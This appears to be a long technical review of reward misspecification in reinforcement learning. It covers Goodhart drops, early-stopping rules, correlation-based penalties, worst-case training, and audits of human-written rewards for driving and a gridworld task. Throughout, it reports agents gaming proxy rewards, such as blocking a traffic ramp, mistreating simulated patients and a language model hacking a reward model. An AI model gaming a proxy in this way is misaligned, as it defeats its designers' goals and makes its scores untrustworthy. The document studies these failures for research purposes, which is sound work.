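The projected angle measures how far each proxy is from the true reward. Two reward functions can have different values and still rank all policies identically, for instance if one adds a bonus for entering a room and subtracts it for leaving. Karwowski and colleagues therefore first project each reward function onto the space that contains the occupancy measures, which removes any part that doesn't affect the ranking. They then take the angle between the two projected directions. An angle of 0 degrees means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 180 degrees means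 they rank them in opposite orders.

Two reward functions 90 degrees apart are unrelated. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which uses a closely related distance, almost all pairs of reward functions are about this far apart. If *R*₀ and *R*₁ are at right angles and have equal length, a proxy that is 10 percent *R*₁ is about 6 degrees from the true reward, and an even blend is 45 degrees from it.

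Karwowski and colleagues rely on this to spread their proxies over a range of distances, but their draws aren't centred on zero. Outside the final states almost every reward is zero or negative, so both rewards in a pair encourage the agent to finish. Two long lists of numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 0 are typically only about 41 degrees apart. Setting values to zero widens that angle and the projection changes it again, so it is hard to say how far apart the pairs ended up, but some were probably more alike than the word "random" suggests.

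### Measuring the drop

Karwowski and colleagues computed policies without neural networks, using value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. They varied how hard they optimised, which they call the optimisation pressure, by making the policy more or less random. One method adds a bonus for randomness to the proxy reward and gradually withdraws it. The other favours better actions and gradually increases the difference in probability between better and worse ones. Both start with an agent that acts almost at random and end with one that is nearly optimal for the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues recorded the true reward at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

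The normalised drop height is the size of a Goodhart drop after the true reward is rescaled so that the worst possible policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. This rescaling allows drops to be compared across environments.

Nearly all the proxies were hackable in principle, but optimizing them as far as possible produced a drop height above zero in 19.3 percent of the results.

The 30,400 results are not independent. They come from about 1,520 pairs of rewards, because each pair supplied ten proxies and Karwowski and colleagues optimised each proxy by both methods. Even if all 20 results from a pair always came out the same way, the margin of error would be only about plus or minus 2 percentage points. The figure is therefore precise for this collection of environments and rewards, but it is uncertain how well it generalises to others.

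The count also includes drops of any size. Karwowski and colleagues report that the sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which small drops are much more common than large ones. They ran their calculations to a tolerance of 0.001, so a few of the smallest drops could be numerical error. In follow-up experiments that varied one setting at a time, the average drop, estimated from fitted lines, was mostly around 3 percent of the full range or less. If only a fifth of those runs had a drop, an average of 3 percent across all runs would mean an average of about 15 percent in the runs that did.

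Karwowski and colleagues write in their introduction that this behaviour occurs "with high probability", and they call it pervasive in a section heading. A rate below one in five, which counts cases of any size, doesn't support that wording. Their description beside the figure, "common (albeit not universal)", fits the rate better.

### Why the true reward peaks

In a single-state example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0. The proxy is nearly right, since it correctly gives the third action a much lower reward than the others and is only slightly off on the first two. The projected angle between the two reward functions is about 29 degrees.

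Because there is only one state and one decision, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The possible policies form a triangle, with one corner for each action. Steepest ascent on the proxy starts at the centre, where each action has a probability of one third, and always changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest for the distance moved.

| Point on the path | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Proxy reward | True reward |
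|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.533 |
| Action 3 reaches zero | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.789 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

At first the agent mostly stops choosing the third action, which is bad on both rewards, so both rise. When the probability of that action reaches zero, the path hits an edge of the triangle and has to turn. The agent can now improve its proxy reward only by moving from the first action to the second, but the first has the higher true reward. Over this last stretch the proxy reward rises by 0.047 and the true reward falls by 0.189.

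This is a Goodhart drop of 0.19, but the agent still ends up better off than it began, at 0.6 instead of 0.533.

A small change to the proxy removes the drop. If the proxy rewards for the first two actions were 1 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 1, the path would turn the other way at the edge and the true reward would keep rising to 1.

A worse proxy can also produce a smaller drop. If the proxy reward for the first action were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the angle would widen to about 73 degrees. The agent would still end up always taking the second action, with a true reward of 0.6. But the true reward would peak at only 0.667, so the drop would be 0.07 instead of 0.19. The drop is measured from the agent's peak true reward, and an agent trained on a poor proxy may never reach a high peak.

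Larger environments have many more edges and faces. The path turns each time it hits one, and at any turn the true reward may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward never rises faster after a turn than before it, so the path moves less and less directly towards higher proxy reward. A drop in the true reward therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues. It is less likely if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, because the path then has to turn further before the true reward falls.

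Their follow-up experiments weakly support this. Proxies at wider angles had larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29, and the peak tended to come later with closer proxies. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards had slightly larger drops, and the number of states made no clear difference.

Angle predicts how much an agent can lose overall better than it predicts drop height. *STARC* (2023) introduces the family of distance measures that includes the projected angle, and compares 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in environments with 32 states and four actions. One measure in the family had a correlation of 0.87 with regret, which is roughly the reward lost by pursuing the wrong function. The link with drop height may be much weaker because distant proxies often lead to poor results without any peak along the way. If so, 19.3 percent is not the share of random proxies that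 turn out badly.

### Stopping early

If reward hacking starts at a turn, the agent could stop there. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. The designer must choose an angle θ and be confident that the true reward is within θ of the proxy. At each step, the rule divides the rate at which the proxy reward is rising, per unit of distance moved through the space of occupancy measures, by the fastest rate possible in any direction. The agent stops as soon as this ratio falls below sin θ.

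In the three-action example, the proxy reward rises at the full rate of 0.779 per unit of distance from the centre to the edge, then at 0.071 along the edge, or 9 percent of the full rate. That fraction is below the sine of 29 degrees (about 0.48), so the agent stops when it reaches the edge, where the true reward peaks at 0.789.

The guarantee follows from a theorem about single steps. A step lowers the reward under at least one reward function within θ of the proxy if and only if the ratio for that step is below sin θ. An agent that follows the rule therefore never takes a step that could lower the true reward, provided the designer's bound is correct. The stopping point also has the best worst case of any point on the path, over all the reward functions within the bound. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may do as badly as if it had never stopped.

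The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early achieved less true reward on average than optimising the proxy fully. The average loss was about 10 percent in the random environments, about 20 percent in the trees and 44 percent on the cliff. Half the runs in the random environments lost almost nothing. In a few runs, stopping early greatly increased the true reward.

The rule loses reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the bound, though only one of them is real. If the proxy in the three-action example stays the same but the true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0, the true reward is only about 18 degrees from the proxy, and full optimisation would reach the best possible score of 1. The rule still stops the agent at the edge, with a score of 0.811, so it loses as much as it saved in the earlier case.

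Even when there was a drop to prevent, stopping often lost more true reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs with a drop, and on that line the loss and the saving are equal when the drop height is about 0.21. For smaller drops, an agent does better on average by continuing and accepting the drop. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

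One commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post about the paper suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. If an agent playing Mario earns points for moving right, early training also makes it more likely to fall into a pit. To be safe for someone who wanted Mario in the pit, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can rule out such perverse goals. That is correct, but the designer would then have to find the bound, and a designer who knew how far the proxy was from the true goal would already have solved much of the problem.

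### Random rewards and natural proxies

The 19.3 percent figure may be too high for natural proxies. Karwowski and colleagues drew their proxies at random, while an engineer writes a reward with the goal in mind, watches what the agent does and fixes obvious mistakes. The ten proxies for each pair also range from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated, and no competent designer would write a nearly unrelated one. If drops occurred with 5 percent of the closer half of the proxies and 34 percent of the more distant half, the overall rate would still be about 19.3 percent, but a designer who wrote only close proxies would see drops 5 percent of the time.

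Other features of the experiment could make the figure too low. Every blend, except any made entirely of the second reward, still contains the whole true reward, scaled down and with something else added. Natural proxies often leave out a consideration entirely, as the pandemic reward without political cost did, so the optimiser gets no signal about it, however large the damage.

Karwowski and colleagues also limited the possible damage by drawing every reward from a narrow range, between −5 and 1 at the widest, so the proxy could not be disastrously wrong about any single state. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimisation depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are common enough, optimising the measure harder can harm the goal instead of just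 ceasing to help it. In the highway merge, the gap has no such limit, because a car that never leaves the ramp can add any amount to the average commute.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how the error is related to the goal, as well as on how common extreme errors are. In one case it analyses, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met. Optimising the measure then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when extreme errors are rarer. Karwowski and colleagues drew their second reward separately from the first, so nothing in the design made the proxy highest where the true reward was lowest. Natural proxies can have that property, as in the boat-racing game, where the boat could keep collecting targets indefinitely only by giving up on the race.

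Small environments may also limit the harm from an imperfect proxy by restricting what an agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that such a proxy can be useful to an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities, while a sufficiently capable agent that maximises nearly any such proxy brings about a catastrophe. Even an optimal agent on a 14 × 14 grid has very few ways to cause harm. The experiments do not directly support this explanation, since drops did not grow with the number of states. However, adding states with random rewards does not add new kinds of action, such as parking on a ramp or exploiting a bug in the simulator.

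The objection most relevant to natural proxies concerns the use of the angle between two reward functions to measure how far apart they are. Several commenters on the blog post argued that the well-known failures are not cases of a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere. One cited the story of a British bounty on dead snakes, which worked until people began to farm snakes. The bounty was a good measure for the behaviours officials had in mind but a terrible one for others. A reply on behalf of the paper conceded that the angle gives weight to states and actions that rarely occur in ordinary behaviour, so two reward functions can look close in practice but be far apart by this measure.

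A designer therefore can't estimate the rate of reward hacking by guessing that a sensible proxy is within 20 degrees of the goal. Average speed tracks short commutes closely in ordinary traffic, but the angle between the two could still be wide because it also depends on arrangements of cars that no driver would choose. Pan and colleagues' five failures in nine came from proxies of this kind, but they used a different test, so the gap between their 56 percent and the 19.3 percent for random proxies doesn't show that natural proxies are worse.

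## Proxies that correlate with the goal under ordinary behaviour

The angle between two reward functions depends partly on situations that never come up in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by measuring closeness only on ordinary behaviour. They take a reference policy, weight each state and action by how often that policy produces it, and compute the correlation *r* between a reward function and the true reward. The function counts as a proxy if *r* is above zero. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which is their test for reward hacking. This definition of "hackable" is much narrower than Skalse and colleagues'.

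### What the definition captures and what it leaves out

For a hand-written reward, the reference policy represents the behaviour its designer had in mind. Laidlaw explains in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk on the paper, that for a reward learned from data, it is the policy that produced the data. A learned reward that fits that data well automatically qualifies as a proxy. If its mean squared error is 20 percent of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.8.

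A proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour can differ from it by any amount under other behaviour. The bounty on dead snakes is such a proxy. So is average speed, which correlates with the true reward in ordinary traffic because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently.

The definition is less helpful for deciding which proxies a competent designer would choose, because a correlation of 0.05 qualifies as well as one of 0.95. Whether a new policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the reference policy. A new policy can easily avoid the label if it replaces a bad controller, but even a decent one may count as hacking if it replaces an excellent controller. A task that nobody has automated before may have no obvious reference policy.

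A high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe either. The pandemic proxy omits political cost, which arises only when the agent tightens the rules while almost nobody is infected. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reuses this simulator and gives the reference policy's average score as −12.01 on both the true reward and the proxy. Political cost can only lower the true reward, so the reference policy must have incurred almost none. The two rewards were therefore nearly identical on its behaviour, and their correlation must have been close to 1. Yet in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, an agent that optimised this proxy freely did far worse than the reference policy.

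### A lower bound on the true reward

A designer who knows the correlation can work out how much true reward a new policy might lose. First, rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy *X* and the rescaled true reward *Z*. Then split the true reward into a part that the proxy explains and a remainder *U*:

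*Z* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) *U*

Under the reference policy, *U* also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with *X*.

A new policy's average value of *X*, written *g*, is its gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward is *rg* plus √(1 − *r*²) times its average value of *U*. The designer can measure *g* but can't observe *U*, so the worst-case gain in true reward depends on how low the average of *U* could fall.

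That depends on how much the behaviour has changed. Scale the occupancy measures so that their entries add up to 1, and write μ for the new policy's and μ₀ for the reference policy's. Since *U* averages zero under the reference policy, its average under the new one is the sum of (μ − μ₀) × *U* over all states and actions. Divide the first factor in each term by √μ₀ and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the sum to the product of two lengths. One is the standard deviation of *U*, which is 1. The other is the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

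χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

The average of *U* therefore can't fall below −√χ², which gives

gain in true reward ≥ *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) √χ²

The bound can be tightened because part of the change in behaviour, a component of length *g*, lies in the direction of the proxy and has no effect on *U*. The whole change has length √χ², so by Pythagoras the rest has length √(χ² − *g*²), which can replace √χ² in the formula. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* proves this tighter bound.

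Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy instead of the true reward, and their published bound looks different:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) (*g* − √(1 − *r*²) √χ²)

Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.8, so √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6, and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. The guaranteed gains in true reward, also in standard deviations, are as follows.

| Divergence χ² | Splitting the true reward | Tightened version | Laidlaw and colleagues |
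|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | −0.54 | −0.40 | −0.43 |

Both rows have the same proxy gain. At the smaller divergence, every version guarantees that the new policy beats the reference policy. No version guarantees this at the larger divergence, because the agent has changed its behaviour a lot for a modest gain. The new policy may still be better, but the correlation is no longer enough to prove it.

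The last two versions both reach zero when *g*/√χ² equals √(1 − *r*²), which in the example happens at a divergence of about 2.8. This condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which compares the rate of proxy improvement with the sine of an angle. The correlation *r* is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − *r*²) is the sine of that angle. Unlike in their rule, distances here depend on how often the reference policy visits each state.

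The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the reference policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite. It may also be too cautious to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy raises their bound above zero.

### Two kinds of penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty when they train on a reward learned from human preferences. That penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it compares action probabilities instead of occupancy measures.

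The chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the reference policy spends 1 percent of its time in some state and the new policy spends half its time there, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24. Reducing the reference policy's share to 0.01 percent raises the KL divergence to 3.9 and the chi-squared divergence to about 2,500.

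Comparing actions can also miss changes that build up over time. In the glucose simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

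Occupancy measures are too large to compute directly in most environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy does each thing.

### Results in five environments

They tested the definition and the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty set to the best strength they found. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

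| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | (same) | 16.94 | – |
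| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All five proxies correlated positively with the true reward under the reference policy. When an agent optimised any of them without a penalty, the correlation broke down and reward hacking occurred. This does not show how often correlated proxies fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose well-known cases of reward hacking to see whether their definition covered them. They also tuned the training settings partly to ensure hacking occurred without a penalty.

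The traffic proxy is average speed, and the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Without a penalty, the agent blocked the ramp and scored about 25 times worse than the reference policy. All three penalties prevented this. With the chi-squared penalty, the agent achieved 84 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy imitates a mix of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used. The usual KL penalty on actions stopped the hacking but left the agent no better than the reference policy. Penalising divergence in occupancy worked better, and here KL did slightly better than chi-squared. But the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward. Penalising departures from ordinary behaviour also rules out much better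 policies if they are unusual.

The glucose reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. An agent that optimised the cost of treatment scored about eight times worse on patient health than the reference policy. The penalty on actions again gave no improvement, while both occupancy penalties gave results close to those from training on the true reward.

For the human-feedback task, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters answered prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could hack the larger model's scores too, so they did not train on them, and the "true" reward was only a better proxy. They also had another language model compare the trained models' answers with the reference policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model won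 between 52 and 54 percent of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was similar, but in one run the model hacked the reward and won only 12 percent of the time.

In the gridworld, a small artificial example, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The reference policy is an agent trained on the true reward, with a 10 percent chance of a random action at each step. The chi-squared penalty had its clearest advantage here. The agent trained with it outperformed the agent trained on the true reward, which evidently hadn't found the best policy.

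These comparisons are a best case for the penalties, since Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each one's strength. A real designer couldn't do that, and the choice matters. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty scored −1.15 at its best strength. At half that strength, the median was still −1.35, but the scores varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have hacked the proxy. At a quarter, the median fell to −54.

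### Training against the worst consistent reward

A designer who knows only the correlation could train the agent for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever is worst for it. They compute this worst reward directly from a formula, without having to search for it. The agent ends up maximising the tightened bound derived above.

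They compared this with the chi-squared penalty on the same five tasks, and also tried the penalty with more training for the network that estimates occupancy. The true rewards in the table below can be compared only with each other, because the reference policies' scores differ from those in the earlier paper, by more than a factor of two in the traffic task.

| Environment | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Penalty with better estimates | Worst-case training |
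|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Human feedback | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

Worst-case training beat the reference policy on all five tasks, but it beat the original penalty only on the pandemic and glucose tasks. Better occupancy estimates account for nearly all of its advantage on those two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to worst-case training, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings without using the true reward.

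A variant for the traffic and pandemic environments assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It scored −675 in traffic and −9.90 in pandemic, better than the general version in both. Its worst-case advantage shrank when the reward included features absent from training.

The method is very sensitive to the correlation value it is given. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each environment. They list every result for four environments, all except human feedback, and only 13 of those 36 policies beat the reference policy on the true reward. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 worked. The original penalty, at strengths matched to the same correlations, succeeded in 15 of 36 cases, although those strengths covered a narrow range. Choosing the correlation value mainly by its worst-case score picked a successful policy in all four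 environments.

The designer could instead estimate the correlation by scoring a sample of ordinary behaviour on the true goal. If 100 independent examples gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. This is much easier than bounding the angle between two reward functions because the designer only has to judge familiar situations. But the estimate can mislead, as in the pandemic case, where a sample of ordinary behaviour would have put the correlation near 1 and suggested that hardly any penalty was needed.

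The worst-case scores are less reassuring than the true rewards. At the chosen settings, measured in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, they were about −1.4 in the gridworld, −1.7 for glucose, −63 in the pandemic and −268 in traffic. A policy that copied the reference policy would score zero, so by these figures the agents had not found the best policy for their own objective. Because all four scores are negative, the bound does not guarantee in any of the four environments that reward hacking has been avoided.

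Even these scores leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The correlation places no limit on the true reward for such behaviour, so the worst case would be infinitely bad. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude these steps from the calculation, relying on the estimating network to identify them. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network found none for any policy, and they suspect that it may be unable to detect rare events. Training the network more also increased the time for a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37.

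## Reward functions written by engineers and researchers

The proxies described so far came mostly from people studying misspecification. But most reward functions are written by people who just want a robot to walk or a car to drive, and these are the clearest cases of natural proxies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audited published reward functions for self-driving cars. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people wrote reward functions for a small simulated task, and more than half of those functions failed to describe the task correctly.

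### How people write a reward function

A designer usually picks a few measurable attributes that matter for the task, weights each one and adds them up. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for a simulated walking robot that researchers often use as a test. The reward consists of a bonus for surviving, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for large control inputs.

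The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does, changes a weight or an attribute and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that use a language model to run this loop, and describes the manual version as laborious and error-prone even for experts. Researchers jokingly call the manual process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

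Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Many other researchers have had little practice writing reward functions. As Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most research reports results on established benchmarks, which already include a reward function.

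Designers often adjust a reward function because the simplest version is hard to learn from. An agent that earns 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise may never get there by chance, and so never earn a reward. Designers therefore add rewards to guide the agent, such as a bonus for staying in lane. Researchers call this reward shaping, and careless shaping can change which policy is best.

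### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. Thirteen were all the papers they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. They chose ten of the 19 for closer study, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and asked the papers' authors for missing details. They did not select papers for having bad rewards, so the share with bad rewards is informative, as it would not be in a list of famous failures.

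They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four suggests a problem in the reward itself, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | A reward fails if | Focus papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It pays for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 8 of 10 |
| Preference order | It scores a plainly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
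| Risk tolerance | It accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents show bad behaviour that it encourages | 1 of 10, a mild case |
| Missing attribute | It leaves out something that matters | No count |
| Redundant attribute | It counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned it until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem's definition | 9 of 10 |

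The totals vary because some checks could not be applied to every paper. One of the ten papers used a simulated task in which collisions appear to be impossible, so there was no crash to score. Eight author teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had tuned it by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending a run and the length of a time step.

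Knox and colleagues give an example for each of the two checks they did not count results for. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. Fuel consumption is a missing attribute, because it is on their list of things that matter in driving but none of the ten rewards has a term for it.

The preference check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Anyone responsible for the car would prefer that it stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher.

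One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress, and Knox and colleagues estimate that a completed one-kilometre trip scores 1,003 points, the crash 501 and the parked car 0. It penalises collision damage, but with a weight of only 0.00002. If damage ranges from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume, a total wreck lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

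Another of the seven is for a racing video game, where crashing halfway may well be better than never starting. Without it, the count is six of eight.

### The crash rate one reward accepts

The two rewards that passed the preference check still had to pass the check on risk. Suppose a car completes its trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of *p*, driving and staying parked earn the same average score, and driving earns more only above that value.

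One of the two rewards, for crossing road intersections, gives −0.01 per 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car stays still until a 20-second time limit.

| Outcome | Time steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | 20 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
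| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 |

Driving and parking are therefore equally good when

−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward favours driving over parking even for a car that crashes on almost one crossing in six. At that rate there are about 5.06 successful crossings for each crash. Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

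The result depends on details, such as the time limit, that a designer might not think of as safety settings. A version of the task where parked cars block the view has a 60-second limit. If everything else stays the same, an agent that never moves loses 3 points instead of 1, and the acceptable crash rate rises to more than one crossing in three.

The other reward that passed the preference check is the strictest of the nine, but it still allows a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. For the intersection reward to require even that level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

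Designers have a practical reason to set the penalty low. Early in training an agent crashes constantly, and if each crash loses it 180,000 points, it learns to stay still and never gets driving practice. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

### What the audit says about reward hacking

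Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions without training any agents, and the crash and the parked car are imagined trips, so the seven failures in nine are not observed cases of reward hacking. All nine rewards score a completed trip above a crash, so an agent that can finish will earn more by finishing. The wrong ranking of the crash and the parked car would matter if the car had to decide whether to set out, for instance on an icy road.

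One wrong ranking is also unremarkable in itself, because Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. This result is worse because Knox and colleagues chose a single pair in advance, and hardly anyone would rank that pair incorrectly.

Only the check for loopholes concerns what trained agents did, and it turned up very little. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. Their one example of a loophole is the racing agent, which kept to the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, and therefore missed the best racing line. They suggest that trial and error may explain this. A designer who sees a car driving in circles to collect points will change the reward before publishing, so the published functions are what remain after an unknown number of drafts were discarded. The rate of hacking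 will therefore be lower among finished rewards than among first attempts.

These rewards were also research tools. A team that wants to show its algorithm can learn to steer in a simulator has little reason to work out how many collisions per kilometre society would accept. The audit is good evidence that published driving rewards are unfit for real roads, but their designers may never have meant them to be used there.

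### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a task for which they knew the true reward. The agent is on a small grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true reward is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

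A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Designers who want faster learning can shape it, for example by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents in that time. They received $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. Twelve participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, but they struggled so much that Booth and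 colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

To test a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for it, using value iteration instead of the participant's own learning algorithm. They then compared that policy's true score with the true score of the optimal policy for the true reward. If the scores matched, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water. A reward encoded the task if it was valid for all 12 placements.

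| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

16 of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. This measure comes much closer to capturing reward hacking than the driving audit does, because it is based on what an agent would do if it were very good at maximising the reward. But it counts any shortfall in the true score, however small, as a failure, and a weaker agent might never find the optimal policy.

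Some of the shortfalls are as large as possible. Under one participant's reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], the optimal policy when the food and water are far apart is to stay hungry but not thirsty. The function looks sensible, since it gives the worst state a small penalty, the two intermediate states 0.5 and the best state 1.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is free of thirst about 90 percent of the time and averages about 0.44 points per step without ever eating. On the 4 × 4 grid, water and food in adjacent corners can be three steps apart. An agent that sets out for the food then has a 73 percent chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and going back and forth earns it about 0.61 points per step. In the worst case, the food is nine steps away, the chance of arriving without thirst falls to 39 percent, and the average drops to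 about 0.38 points per step. The agent then earns more by staying at the water, where its true score is zero.

The reward that fails here works when food and water are in adjacent corners, so a designer could easily miss the problem. The placement changed at random with each new agent, and a third of the possible placements put food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained only the required three agents had a 30 percent chance of never seeing such a placement.

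### How the designers went wrong

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked. They found that 83 percent judged how good each state was compared with the others and set the four numbers accordingly. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, being both was worst and should get −1, and the other two states belonged in between. The optimal policy for the resulting reward function, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], is to drink forever.

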